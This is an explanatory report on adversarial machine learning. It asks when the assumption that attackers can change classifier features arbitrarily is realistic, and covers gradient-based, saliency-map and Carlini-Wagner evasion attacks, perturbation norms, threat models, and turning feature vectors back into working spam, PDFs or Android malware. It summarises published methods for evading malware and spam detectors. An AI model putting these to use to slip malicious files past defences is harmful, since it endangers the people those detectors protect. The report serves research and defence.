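# The assumption that attackers can change features arbitrarily in adversarial machine learning, and when it is realistic

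## Classifiers, features and threat models

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Much of the field concerns classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate mail. People who profit from a wrong label have a reason to alter what they submit, and researchers try to predict what such people could achieve. Often researchers do this by computing changes to the numbers that represent an input, and they allow those numbers to change more or less freely. Whether a real attacker could make the same changes depends a good deal on whether the input is a photograph, a program or a network connection.

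### From an object to a label

Before a classifier processes an object (such as an email, file, photograph or network connection), a procedure called the feature mapping converts the object into a feature vector, a list of numbers in a fixed order. Each number is a feature and represents one fact about the object, such as how often a certain word occurs or how large the file is.

The mail filter SpamAssassin is a simple example of a classifier. According to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the program tests each email against a set of rules, adds up the scores of the rules that apply, and labels the email as spam if the total reaches a threshold, 5.0 by default. Each rule is in effect a feature with the value 1 or 0, and the total is the classifier's score.

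Malware detectors use longer lists of features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of more than 3.2 million files for training and testing such detectors, with a feature mapping that turns a Windows program into 2,568 numbers. Some describe the whole file, such as its size and its entropy (a measure of how random its bytes look). Others count how often each byte value occurs, give values from the file's headers, record matches with 76 strings or string patterns, or describe the digital signature, including the gap between the latest certificate's date and the compilation date. Constructing a program from a list of these numbers is much harder than computing the numbers from a program, which is routine.

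An algorithm sets a learned classifier's weights from labelled examples. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes two phases. During training, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the gap between its predictions and the known labels. The parameters then stay fixed while the model computes outputs for new inputs.

This report uses the notation of *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), in which x is the feature vector and g(x) is the score. The label is "legitimate" if g(x) is below zero and "malicious" otherwise. The simplest score is linear, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant b: g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

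Suppose a toy spam filter has four features: the count of the word "free" (weight 1), the count of "winner" (weight 2), the number of links (weight 0.5) and the count of "meeting" (weight −1.5), with b = −2. An email that contains "free" twice, "winner" once, three links and no "meeting" has the feature vector (2, 1, 3, 0). Its score is 2 + 2 + 1.5 + 0 − 2 = 3.5, so the filter labels it spam.

### Evasion and poisoning

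The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an official taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), separates attacks by the stage at which they happen. In a poisoning attack, the adversary interferes with training, for example by inserting or modifying training examples. In an evasion attack, the adversary modifies an input at deployment so that the trained model gets it wrong. The modified input is called an adversarial example.

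A spammer could use either poisoning or evasion. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes a poisoning attack in which spam full of ordinary words entered a filter's training data, after which the filter began to block legitimate mail that used those words. To evade the filter instead, a spammer rewrites the message. Some attacks, such as backdoor poisoning, require access to both the training data and the inputs. The adversary plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to the inputs they want the model to get wrong. The assumption that attackers can change features arbitrarily applies to evasion, where the attacker changes the input but the classifier stays fixed.

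### How a gradient points to the feature to change

An attacker who wants a lower score usually uses the gradient to choose which feature to change. The gradient lists, for each feature, the rate at which the score changes when that feature rises slightly and the others stay fixed. The attacker can reduce the score by lowering a feature with a positive rate or raising one with a negative rate. The larger the rate in either direction, the more a given change in the feature affects the score.

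The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, which in the toy filter is (1, 2, 0.5, −1.5) for every email. The attacker therefore starts with "winner", which has the largest weight, and deleting it lowers the score from 3.5 to 1.5. "Meeting" has the next largest weight in absolute value. Adding it once lowers the score to 0, which still counts as spam, and adding it again lowers the score to −1.5. The filter now labels the vector (2, 0, 3, 2) legitimate.

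Biggio and colleagues ran the same kind of attack against detectors of malicious PDF files that used keyword counts as features. Against a linear classifier, the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized, and would have moved to the next one only when the count reached its cap of 100. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade detection.

With a nonlinear classifier, such as a neural network, the gradient differs from one vector to the next, so the attacker takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and repeats, moving the vector back whenever it is more than a chosen distance from the original. In the PDF experiments, the neural networks had flat regions where the gradient was close to zero, and for most malicious files the search stopped after a few steps. The attack worked after Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the objective that drew the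 vector towards known legitimate files.

A cruder method, the fast gradient sign method, uses only the signs of the gradient. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains that, for images, the sign shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's intensity, and the method then shifts all pixels at once by the same small amount. On the toy filter, a shift of 1 removes one "free", one "winner" and one link and adds one "meeting". The result is (1, 0, 2, 1), which again scores −1.5.

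Each entry of a gradient describes the effect of changing one feature while all the others stay fixed. Such a change is always possible mathematically, but it may not be possible in an actual email or file.

### Measuring the size of a change

The difference between the changed feature vector and the original is the perturbation. Researchers usually cap its size with a perturbation budget, and they measure size with a norm, a rule that turns a list of numbers into a single length. For a perturbation δ with entries δ₁ to δₙ, the general formula is

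‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this formula gives the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it gives the L2 norm, the straight-line distance. As p goes to infinity, it approaches the L∞ (L-infinity) norm, the largest absolute change to any one feature. L0 is the number of features that change. Doubling a perturbation leaves its L0 the same, so L0 isn't strictly a norm, though it is often called one.

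The two attacks on the toy filter end at the same score, and they compare as follows.

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 | √(0 + 1 + 0 + 4) ≈ 2.24 | 2 |
| (−1, −1, −1, 1) | 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 | 1 |

Which attack is smaller depends on the norm. A limit of L1 ≤ 3 allows the first attack but not the second, while a limit of L∞ ≤ 1 allows only the second. The norm should reflect how hard a change is for the attacker to make or what an observer would notice. In the PDF experiments, L1 was the number of keywords added. For images, Biggio and Roli write that attacks under L2 or L∞ limits change all pixels slightly and leave a faint blur, while attacks under an L1 limit change a few pixels strongly and leave salt-and-pepper noise.

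Keeping changes small matters for images because a person should still recognise the picture, but it matters less elsewhere. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that a malicious program need not stay close to its original as long as it keeps its malicious behaviour. NIST's glossary defines an adversarial example as any modified input that causes the model to misclassify or misbehave at deployment, without mentioning the size of the modification.

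A budget, meaning a limit ε on how far an attacker can move an input, makes robustness measurable. One common measure is the worst loss (a number for how wrong the model is) over all vectors x′ closer than ε to an input x, averaged over inputs. These vectors include any that no object would produce.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

A claim that a classifier withstands attack means little without a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a security claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. *SHERLOC* (2026), a method for inferring an attacker's characteristics from the attacks a defender observes, uses the same three parts and traces them to taxonomies published between 2006 and 2011.

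The attacker's goal defines what counts as success. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. In malware detection, the error that usually matters is classifying a malicious input as benign. The goal may also include a margin. Biggio and colleagues observe that an input just across the boundary fails if the defender adjusts the threshold slightly, so their attacker seeks the lowest score that the budget allows.

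Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. NIST's taxonomy defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as knowing the features but not the weights.

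Keeping a classifier's details secret protects it less than one might expect. A black-box attacker can estimate the classifier's gradient from the scores it returns, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and submit the result to the real classifier. In the PDF experiments, attacks using a substitute trained on only 100 files, labelled by the target classifier, worked nearly as well as attacks with perfect knowledge of the target.

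For this reason the field mostly follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defender should assume the adversary knows how the system works. Researchers therefore usually test defences against white-box attacks, even where few real attackers would have such access.

NIST lists six attacker capabilities, including control of training data, control of the model and query access. Ordinary evasion requires one of these, "testing data control", which is the ability to perturb inputs at deployment. This definition covers both an attacker who can overwrite entries in a feature vector and one who can only edit a file, from which the feature mapping then computes the vector.

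### Knowing the model and controlling its inputs

Knowledge of a model and control over its inputs are separate assumptions, although the terms for them tend to overlap. Papernot and colleagues use "capabilities" for both an attacker's actions and an attacker's information, but their table of attacks on deployed models has separate columns for knowledge of the model and access to its input, which may be full or "through pipeline only". In one of their examples, the attackers had complete knowledge but restricted access. They used the model to compute adversarial images, then printed them and fed the classifier photographs of the printouts. Conversely, someone who uploads an image file to an online recognition service may choose every pixel and know nothing about the weights.

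*JevBreak* (2026) separates limits on what the adversary can change from limits on what the adversary can know. It studies attacks on models that choose an answer from a list of options on the basis of a structured record. The adversary can only append to one field of that record, such as the text of a complaint, and cannot change any other byte. The adversary sees the answer and its probabilities but has no access to weights, gradients or training data. Either restriction could be lifted without changing the other.

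Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker needs some idea of which actions alter the features. For example, adding code that never executes may change the output of a malware detector that reads the file, but not of one that watches the program run.

Kerckhoffs' principle supports generous assumptions about what attackers know, since designs leak and attackers can build substitutes, but it gives no comparable reason to assume unlimited control over inputs. A spammer who steals a filter's weights learns which words to avoid, but can still reach the filter only by sending an email. Carlini and colleagues describe the assumption of "direct access to the model's input features" as common and often implicit, and warn that different assumptions about capability can significantly change how effective a defence appears. The ability to change features arbitrarily is one such capability,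 and a white-box attacker may or may not have it.

An attack program that works on features outputs a vector, but the attacker needs an object, such as an email or a file. For the toy filter, the vector (1, 0, 2, 1) is easy to produce by writing an email with one "free", two links, one "meeting" and no "winner". Had the sign method used a shift of 2 instead of 1, it would have returned (0, −1, 1, 2), which no email can match because a word count can't be negative. For a Windows program, the output is a list of 2,568 numbers. The attacker has to find a file whose features match that list, or come close enough to keep the wrong label, and the file must still run and do its damage. Such a file may not exist, or the attacker may have no practical way to build it. The question is when an attacker can turn the computed vector into a working object, and how useful a test of a classifier is when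 the attacker can't.

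## What arbitrary change means and who assumed it

An attacker who can change features arbitrarily can change any feature, give it any value in its allowed range, and do so without changing any other feature. Researchers who assume these three freedoms usually also limit the total amount of change, but that limit is a different kind of restriction.

### Three freedoms and a budget

Let Xᵢ be the set of allowed values for feature i. For a word count these are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and for the brightness of a pixel they may be all numbers from 0 to 1. Let R(x) be the set of vectors that an attacker starting from x can reach. An attacker with all three freedoms has

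R(x) = X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ,

which means every combination of allowed values.

An attacker can lack one freedom and keep the others. The adversary in *JevBreak* can only append text to one field of a record, so it lacks free choice of feature. Someone who can add words to an email but can't delete any lacks free choice of value, because the word counts can only rise. An attacker lacks independence when a single action changes several features. Suppose the toy spam filter had a fifth feature, the total number of words in the email. Adding "meeting" twice would then raise both the count for that word and the total, and the spammer could keep the total unchanged only by deleting two other words.

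A budget instead keeps only the vectors in R(x) whose distance from x is below some limit. Without a budget, an attacker with all three freedoms can defeat any filter that lets some mail through by copying the feature vector of a legitimate email. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) write in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* that the classifier "stands no chance" if nothing limits the adversary.

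A small budget can still allow changes that the attacker can't make. For example, an attacker may be unable to remove a keyword from a file without breaking it, even though an L1 limit would count the removal as a change of just 1.

### Putting a price on each change

Early models of evasion used prices where later ones use norms. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who pays for every change. Changing feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ′ costs Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′), and the cost of changing an email is the sum of these prices. The classifier is naive Bayes, which gives each feature value a log-odds score (a measure of how much more common the value is in spam than in legitimate mail), adds up the scores and compares the total with a threshold. If the total is above the threshold by an amount gap(x), the adversary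 solves the problem

minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) subject to Σ [LO(xᵢ) − LO(xᵢ′)] ≥ gap(x),

where LO is the log-odds score. The solution is the cheapest set of changes that brings the total down to the threshold. The adversary makes these changes only if they cost less than a successful spam email is worth, so the value of success acts as a budget.

A prohibitive penalty can rule out some changes, such as deleting a word. But a sum of separate penalties can't express a dependence between features, so the model assumes that the adversary can always make one change without the other.

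In their experiments, Dalvi and colleagues gave the adversary less freedom than the model allows. One dataset, Ling-Spam, contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. In one scenario the adversary could only add words, on the reasoning that a spammer has some content they are unwilling to change. Each added word reduced the adversary's payoff by 1 and a successful email increased it by 20, which allowed about 20 additions. With the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. In another scenario the adversary could only replace words with synonyms from a lexical database, and the ordinary filter missed 408 after the attack. A filter that anticipated the adversary's strategy missed 93 in the first scenario and 164 in the second. The two scenarios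 represent text differently, so the comparison between them is rough, but both show that an attacker can do a lot of damage without being able to set features to any value.

The adversary in this model knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and let the adversary learn by sending test messages and observing which ones the filter blocks. Their cost function is

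a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵃ is the message the spammer would most like to send and aᵢ is the price of moving feature i by one unit. If every price is 1, the cost is simply the L1 norm of the perturbation.

For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can use a polynomial number of queries to find a successful attack whose total penalty for changing features is as close as desired to the minimum. The attack with the minimum penalty changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to penalty per unit of change, and moves it as far as necessary. On the toy filter with equal penalties, that feature is the count of "winner", which has a weight of 2. The email scores 3.5, so the count has to fall by slightly more than 1.75, from 1 to just below −0.75. The proof is correct for unbounded real-valued features, but word counts are whole numbers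 that can't fall below zero.

The search for the weights also requires the adversary to change features independently. To find a feature that affects the label, the adversary starts from a spam email's feature vector and changes its entries one at a time to match a legitimate email's, until the label flips. Each intermediate vector mixes features of the two emails, and the adversary has to write and send a real message with those features to learn its label.

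Lowd and Meek called the ability to query any instance "an idealization" and noted that an adversary who can't work out how objects map to features may be unable to construct arbitrary instances. They set the problem aside as specific to each domain, but partly accounted for it in their experiments. Their spam filters, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, had almost 290,000 binary features. Since an adversary could directly manipulate only some of these and guess even fewer, Lowd and Meek restricted the adversary to 23,000 English words or to smaller lists.

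With the 23,000 words, the median successful attack changed 23 words against a naive Bayes filter and 10 against a maximum entropy model, another kind of linear classifier. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the adversary couldn't find even one feature whose change flipped the label. Lowd and Meek say this happened because the adversary could swap only items in the body of the email during this first search, and other features sometimes determined the label too strongly. They thought a real spammer could probably get round this by altering the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages. Even so, restricting which features the adversary could change stopped a sizeable share of attacks in the experiment.

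### Attackers who delete features

In a paper on evasion attacks first published in 2013, Biggio and colleagues wrote that most previous work assumes the attacker "can arbitrarily change every feature" and limits only the number or total cost of the changes, whereas many real domains restrict changes more tightly. They cited three papers for this, but the description is too broad for two of them.

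One example is *Nightmare at Test Time* by Globerson and Roweis (2006), who wanted classifiers that still work when some features disappear after training, because camera pixels die or a word that used to mark spam goes out of use. Their adversary may set up to K features to zero in each input, and picks those whose removal does the most harm. For a linear classifier, these are the features that contribute most to the correct label. In the toy email, "free" and "winner" each contribute 2 to the score and the links contribute 1.5. An adversary with K = 2 deletes the two words, the score drops from 3.5 to −0.5, and the spam gets through. Globerson and Roweis need the limit K because an adversary who deleted everything would leave the classifier no data.

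Dekel and colleagues give each feature a value that reflects its importance and limit the total value of the features the adversary can remove. In a second version of their problem, the adversary chooses which features to corrupt, but the new values are random noise. In one of their examples, which has no attacker, a diagnostic system may have to work without some test results or with results from a contaminated blood sample. A classifier that tolerates the worst case will also tolerate such accidents.

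In both papers the adversary can change any feature independently of the others, but only by setting it to zero or replacing it with random noise. A spammer who can only delete words can't add "meeting" to an email, though a real spammer could do this very easily. So in one respect these models restrict the attacker more than reality does.

The third paper, *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012), models the spammer and the filter as players whose interests need not be exactly opposed. Biggio and colleagues' description seems more accurate here. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) write that two earlier papers by Brückner and Scheffer "require unrestricted feature spaces", unlike methods that can handle binary features.

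### Evasion by gradient descent, with and without restrictions

Biggio and colleagues proposed an attack that can include restrictions of this kind. Given a malicious example x⁰, the basic problem is

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where g is the classifier's score, or the attacker's estimate of it, and d is a distance suited to the application. For spam, for instance, the distance might count the words the spammer alters.

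Minimising the score alone can stall, as it did against the neural networks in the PDF experiments. It can also lead into a part of the feature space where there are no training examples, and where the score is therefore a poor guide to whether an input will get through. With the second term that Biggio and colleagues added to draw the vector towards legitimate examples, the objective becomes

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

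The sum runs over n legitimate examples xᵢ. The function k is largest when x equals xᵢ and shrinks as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by h. λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to resembling legitimate examples. If λ is 0, the attacker considers only the score. With a larger λ, the search usually takes a less direct route and needs more changes, but it is less likely to get stuck.

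The search follows the gradient of F in fixed-size steps, staying within d_max of x⁰, until F has almost stopped falling. When features must be whole numbers, the attacker instead moves to the neighbouring vector that best matches the gradient's direction.

This procedure works only on the feature vector, so any limit on how an attacker can change the real email or file has to be added as a constraint on that vector. Biggio and colleagues give two examples, 0 ≤ x_f ≤ 1 for a feature scaled to that range and x⁰_f ≤ x_f for a feature that the attacker can only increase. Each of their two experiments uses one of these constraints.

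The first experiment, a toy example, used images from MNIST, a public set of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each pixel is a feature with a value between 0 and 1. The target was a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible), trained on 100 images to tell threes from sevens. The attack could give any pixel any value in the range, so all three freedoms held. The budget limited the total change in grey level across all pixels to 5,000 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, roughly the same as turning 20 pixels from black to white. With λ = 0, the altered three hardly looked like a seven, but the classifier labelled it a seven. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

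The second experiment, on PDF files, does not let the attacker set features to any value. Removing an embedded object from a PDF without corrupting the file is difficult, but adding one is easy because the format lets anyone append a new version to an existing document. The attack could therefore raise keyword counts but never lower them. Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, with about 100 keywords as features, and set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of harmless files. Even without deletions, adding five to ten keywords almost always defeated the linear classifier.

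The restriction hardly mattered against the linear classifier, since the attack only had to add keywords that are common in legitimate files. It had some effect in other cases. Biggio and colleagues note that it may make legitimate files hard to imitate, presumably because a malicious file can already contain more of some keyword than legitimate files do.

Biggio and colleagues had warned that adding content to a PDF can cause correlated changes in the features, but their experiment let each keyword count rise independently. This is reasonable for some keywords, such as /Comment, whose count an attacker can raise by inserting comments. To raise the counts of /OpenAction and /PageLayout, they suggest embedding legitimate code and adding pages, which might also add other keywords. They report error rates for modified feature vectors but do not report building the modified files, although they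 argue that doing so would be straightforward with these features. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an add-only restriction may not protect a classifier, but weaker evidence about how many keywords a working malicious PDF would need.

### The saliency-map attack

Two well-known attacks on image classifiers give the attacker all three freedoms throughout. The first, from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), aims to change as few features as possible. It targets a neural network that takes an MNIST image and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. The attacker chooses a wrong digit t and tries to make the network give t the highest probability.

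The attack begins with what Papernot and colleagues call the forward derivative, a table with an entry ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ for every output j and every pixel i. Each entry gives the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets brighter. Training a network uses similar derivatives, but they describe how the network's error depends on its weights rather than how its outputs depend on the input.

From this table the attacker computes a saliency map, which scores how useful each pixel is for reaching the target. For pixel i, let

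α = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ and β = Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, summed over all digits j other than t.

A useful pixel raises the target's output (α > 0) and lowers the sum of the other outputs (β < 0). Its score is α × |β|, and a pixel that fails either condition scores zero.

Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack considers pairs and adds their values. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. The first fails on its own because its β is positive, and the second because its α is negative. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which gives a score of 26.55.

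The search begins with all 784 pixels as candidates. In each round the attack finds the best pair, sets both pixels to the maximum value of 1, removes them from the list and recomputes the derivatives. The attack stops when the network outputs t or after 56 rounds, the most it can complete without changing more than 14.5% of the pixels.

Papernot and colleagues took 30,000 images of digits and tried to change each one into every other digit, making 270,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of them, and the successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. In a smaller test of 9,000 attempts, the attack lowered pixel values instead of raising them and succeeded only 64.7% of the time. The direction in which an attacker can change a feature therefore affects the success rate even for images.

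The budget had a basis in human perception. Papernot and colleagues ran a study with 349 online participants, who classified 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly. Participants still classified about 90% correctly when the attack had changed fewer than 14.29% of the pixels, but only 71% above that level. So the cap of 14.5% is close to the point where people start to have trouble recognizing the digit.

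Nothing comparable supports this cap for programs, since nobody judges a program by looking at its features. Papernot and colleagues write that changing fewer features should make attacks much easier in domains such as malware executables, which are "not as easy to perturb as images". Fewer changes probably help if all the features are about equally hard to change. But one feature may be impossible to change while 30 others are trivial to change, and the saliency map doesn't account for this. Someone attacking a malware detector would first have to exclude the unchangeable features from the candidates.

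### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner started from a similar problem, which is to find the smallest perturbation δ that makes the classifier output a chosen label t:

minimise D(x, x + δ) subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

Here C is the label and D is the L0, L2 or L∞ distance. The condition on the label is hard for standard optimisation methods to handle, since a label either flips or doesn't. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced it with a smoother quantity and solved

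minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), again with x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

After comparing seven candidates for f, they built their L2 attack on

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ),

where the Z values are the raw scores that the network later converts into probabilities. While another label is ahead of t, f equals the size of its lead, so reducing f brings t closer to winning. The number κ lets an attacker ask for a clear win instead of a tie. The constant c balances the two parts of the objective. If c is too small, the attack hardly moves away from the original image, and if it is too large, the attack makes bigger changes than it needs to. Carlini and Wagner used a binary search to find the smallest c that worked.

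That leaves the condition that every pixel must stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner dealt with it by a change of variables. In place of δᵢ, the attack searches over a new variable wᵢ, defined by

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1. If wᵢ is 0, the pixel is 0.5, and if wᵢ is large, the pixel is almost 1. The optimiser can therefore give wᵢ any value, and the result is a valid image once the attack has rounded each pixel to a whole brightness level.

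This works because an image is valid whenever each pixel lies within its own range, so each pixel can have a formula that doesn't involve any other pixel. These formulas would not be enough if a valid input also had to satisfy relations between features, such as a minimum that can't exceed a mean. The change of variables therefore assumes that each feature can be set to any value in its range, independently of the others.

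Carlini and Wagner's attack reached the target label in every case they tried on MNIST and on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With randomly chosen target digits on MNIST, their L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, while two versions of the saliency-map attack needed 45 and 56 on the same network. The L0 attack also succeeded every time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks protected by defensive distillation, a training method that had appeared to stop earlier attacks.

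Carlini and Wagner write that each domain needs its own distance metric. For images, the subject of their paper, they rely on earlier work suggesting that norms are reasonable approximations of human perception, and they add that no metric measures perceived similarity perfectly. They also mention malware as a setting where adversarial examples matter, and describe an adversary who slightly modifies a file that has to "remain malware". But the optimisation problem above does not include that condition.

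### How far the criticism is fair

A common criticism of this research is that the authors let attackers change features arbitrarily. The table compares what they actually allowed.

| Work | Features the attacker can change | Values the attacker can give them | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues, spam tests | Words | Additions only, or synonyms only | Cost below the value of success |
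| Lowd and Meek, theory for continuous features | All | Any real number | Lowest possible cost |
| Lowd and Meek, main spam test | 23,000 words out of almost 290,000 features | Present or absent | Lowest possible cost |
| Globerson and Roweis | All | Zero | K features |
| Dekel and colleagues | All | Zero or random noise | Total importance |
| Biggio and colleagues, digits | All pixels | 0 to 1 | L1 distance |
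| Biggio and colleagues, PDF files | All keyword counts | Increases only, up to 100 | L1 distance |
| Papernot and colleagues | All pixels | 0 to 1, in practice the maximum or minimum | 14.5% of pixels in the main test |
| Carlini and Wagner | All pixels | 0 to 1 | Smallest L0, L2 or L∞ distance |

Several authors restricted which features an attacker could change or what values those features could take. None of the work in the table modelled a change to one feature that forces a change to another, so the table has no column for independence. Treating features as independent is accurate for pixels and nearly accurate for a filter that only checks which words are present. It is doubtful for PDF keywords, as Biggio and colleagues' own remark about correlated changes suggests.

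The criticism is fair as a description of the saliency-map attack and the Carlini and Wagner attack. Both allow any pixel to take any value in its range, independently of the others, and limit or minimise only the overall change. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who edits an image file can set each pixel separately, and the measures of change in both papers were chosen with human perception in mind.

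The criticism fits Biggio and colleagues only in part. They identified the assumption in earlier work, said that many real domains are stricter, and designed their attack so that restrictions could be added. In the digit example, where the features were pixels, they let the attacker choose any feature, change it independently of the others, and set it to any value. In the PDF experiment, they restricted the values but still let the attacker choose any feature and change it independently. A fair objection to that experiment is that they treated keyword counts as independent and did not report building the files.

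Most of the difficulty arises when researchers apply an attack designed for images to other data without adapting it. Suppose someone runs the Carlini and Wagner attack on a malware detector whose features include a file's size and the number of times each of the 256 byte values occurs. They scale each feature to between 0 and 1, and the attack's change of variables keeps it in that range. But in any real file, the 256 counts add up to the size. The attack can raise one count without changing the other counts or the size, which produces a vector that no file can have.

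A small L2 distance between two images suggests that a person would see little difference, but in the scaled features of a program, the distance measures neither how much work the attacker would have to do nor whether the program would still run. The saliency-map attack has a similar problem, because it would treat every feature of the file as a candidate. It might choose one that describes a valid digital signature, which the attacker may be unable to produce. The optimiser would report success in each of these cases, because it checks only the label, the range of each feature and the size of the change.

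## Getting from a feature vector back to a real object

An attacker who has computed a feature vector still needs to find a working object that produces it. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

### Why the mapping is hard to reverse

Let z be an object and φ the feature mapping, so that x = φ(z) is the object's feature vector. Quiring (2021) explains in *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space* that this mapping is neither injective nor surjective in most security applications. Several objects can therefore share one vector, and some vectors correspond to no object.

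The toy spam filter shows both problems. Two emails with the same counts have the same vector, even if one is a scam and the other a newsletter. No email has the vector (0, −1, 1, 2).

Different objects can have the same feature vector. This isn't always a problem for the attacker, who needs only one suitable object. But an object with those features may not do what the attacker wants. For example, a malware author might compute a vector that the detector labels legitimate and then find that every program with that vector is harmless.

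Sometimes it even helps the attacker that different objects can have the same feature vector. Many image classifiers shrink a picture before processing it, and very different large pictures can produce the same small one. Quiring studies attacks that alter the large picture so that the classifier receives something different from what a person sees. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or its training data.

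The mapping from objects to features may also have no gradient. The gradient of the score shows which features to change, but the attacker edits the object and so also needs to know how each edit affects each feature. If a feature records whether a file contains a certain string, its value jumps from 0 to 1 when the string appears, so the attacker has no gradient to follow.

An attacker may also be unable to predict how an edit will change the features. Quiring gives an example from classifiers that identify programmers by the style of their source code. To rename a variable, the attacker has to change the name everywhere it occurs, which may have side effects on the feature vector that the attacker can't compute in advance.

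### Invertible, differentiable or neither

For raw images, the inverse problem is almost trivial. If p is a pixel's brightness from 0 to 255, the feature is x = p/255, and the attacker recovers the pixel with p = 255x. Apart from rounding to whole brightness levels, every vector with entries between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one picture of the given size. The mapping is both invertible and differentiable, with a slope of 1/255 everywhere.

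Other mappings are differentiable but not invertible. Suppose the classifier first shrinks the picture by averaging each block of four pixels, so that one feature is

x₁ = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)/4,

with brightness now on a scale of 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 could come from four grey pixels or from two black and two white ones, so the feature doesn't determine the pixels. But the attacker doesn't need to reverse the averaging. By the chain rule,

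∂g/∂p₁ = ∂g/∂x₁ × ¼,

which gives the effect of the original pixel on the score. The attacker can therefore run gradient descent on the large picture itself. If each pixel stays in its range, every step of the search is a real picture, and no vector is left over for which the attacker must find an object.

Many features of programs allow neither approach. Drebin, an Android malware detector that researchers often use as a target, checks an app for a long list of components, such as permissions, web addresses and calls to system functions, and records whether each is present. These features are binary, so they have no gradient with respect to the app's code. A working app also can't be reconstructed from the list of components it contains, because the list leaves out nearly everything about how the app uses them.

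*EvadeDroid* (2021), which presents an attack on Android malware detectors, describes a common way to avoid having to build an app from a feature vector. The attacker starts with a real malicious app and applies changes that correspond to features of the model. These changes have to lower the detector's score and leave the malware working.

### Conditions on the changed object

Pierazzi and colleagues set out a general formalism for such attacks in 2020, and Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) published an extended version in a journal as *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The attacker applies a sequence of transformations T to the object z, which produces a changed object T(z). With the score g used so far, where a negative value means "legitimate", the attacker's problem is to

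minimise g(φ(T(z))) subject to T(z) ⊨ Γ.

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and Γ stands for four kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Available transformations | T consists only of changes that the attacker can make |
| Preserved semantics | τ(T(z)) = τ(z) for every automated test τ |
| Plausibility | π(T(z)) = 1 for every manual check π |
| Robustness to preprocessing | A(T(z)) = T(z) for every expected preprocessing step A |

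The available transformations depend on the type of object and on the attacker. In Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment, for example, they would include only additions.

To preserve semantics, the changed object has to behave like the original in every test. For a program, a test might run both versions on the same input and compare what they do. Tests can miss changes in behaviour, and *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier attacks on Android detectors for this reason. Many of those attacks came with checks that the changed app could be installed and started, but malicious code often runs in the background and could stop working without failing these checks.

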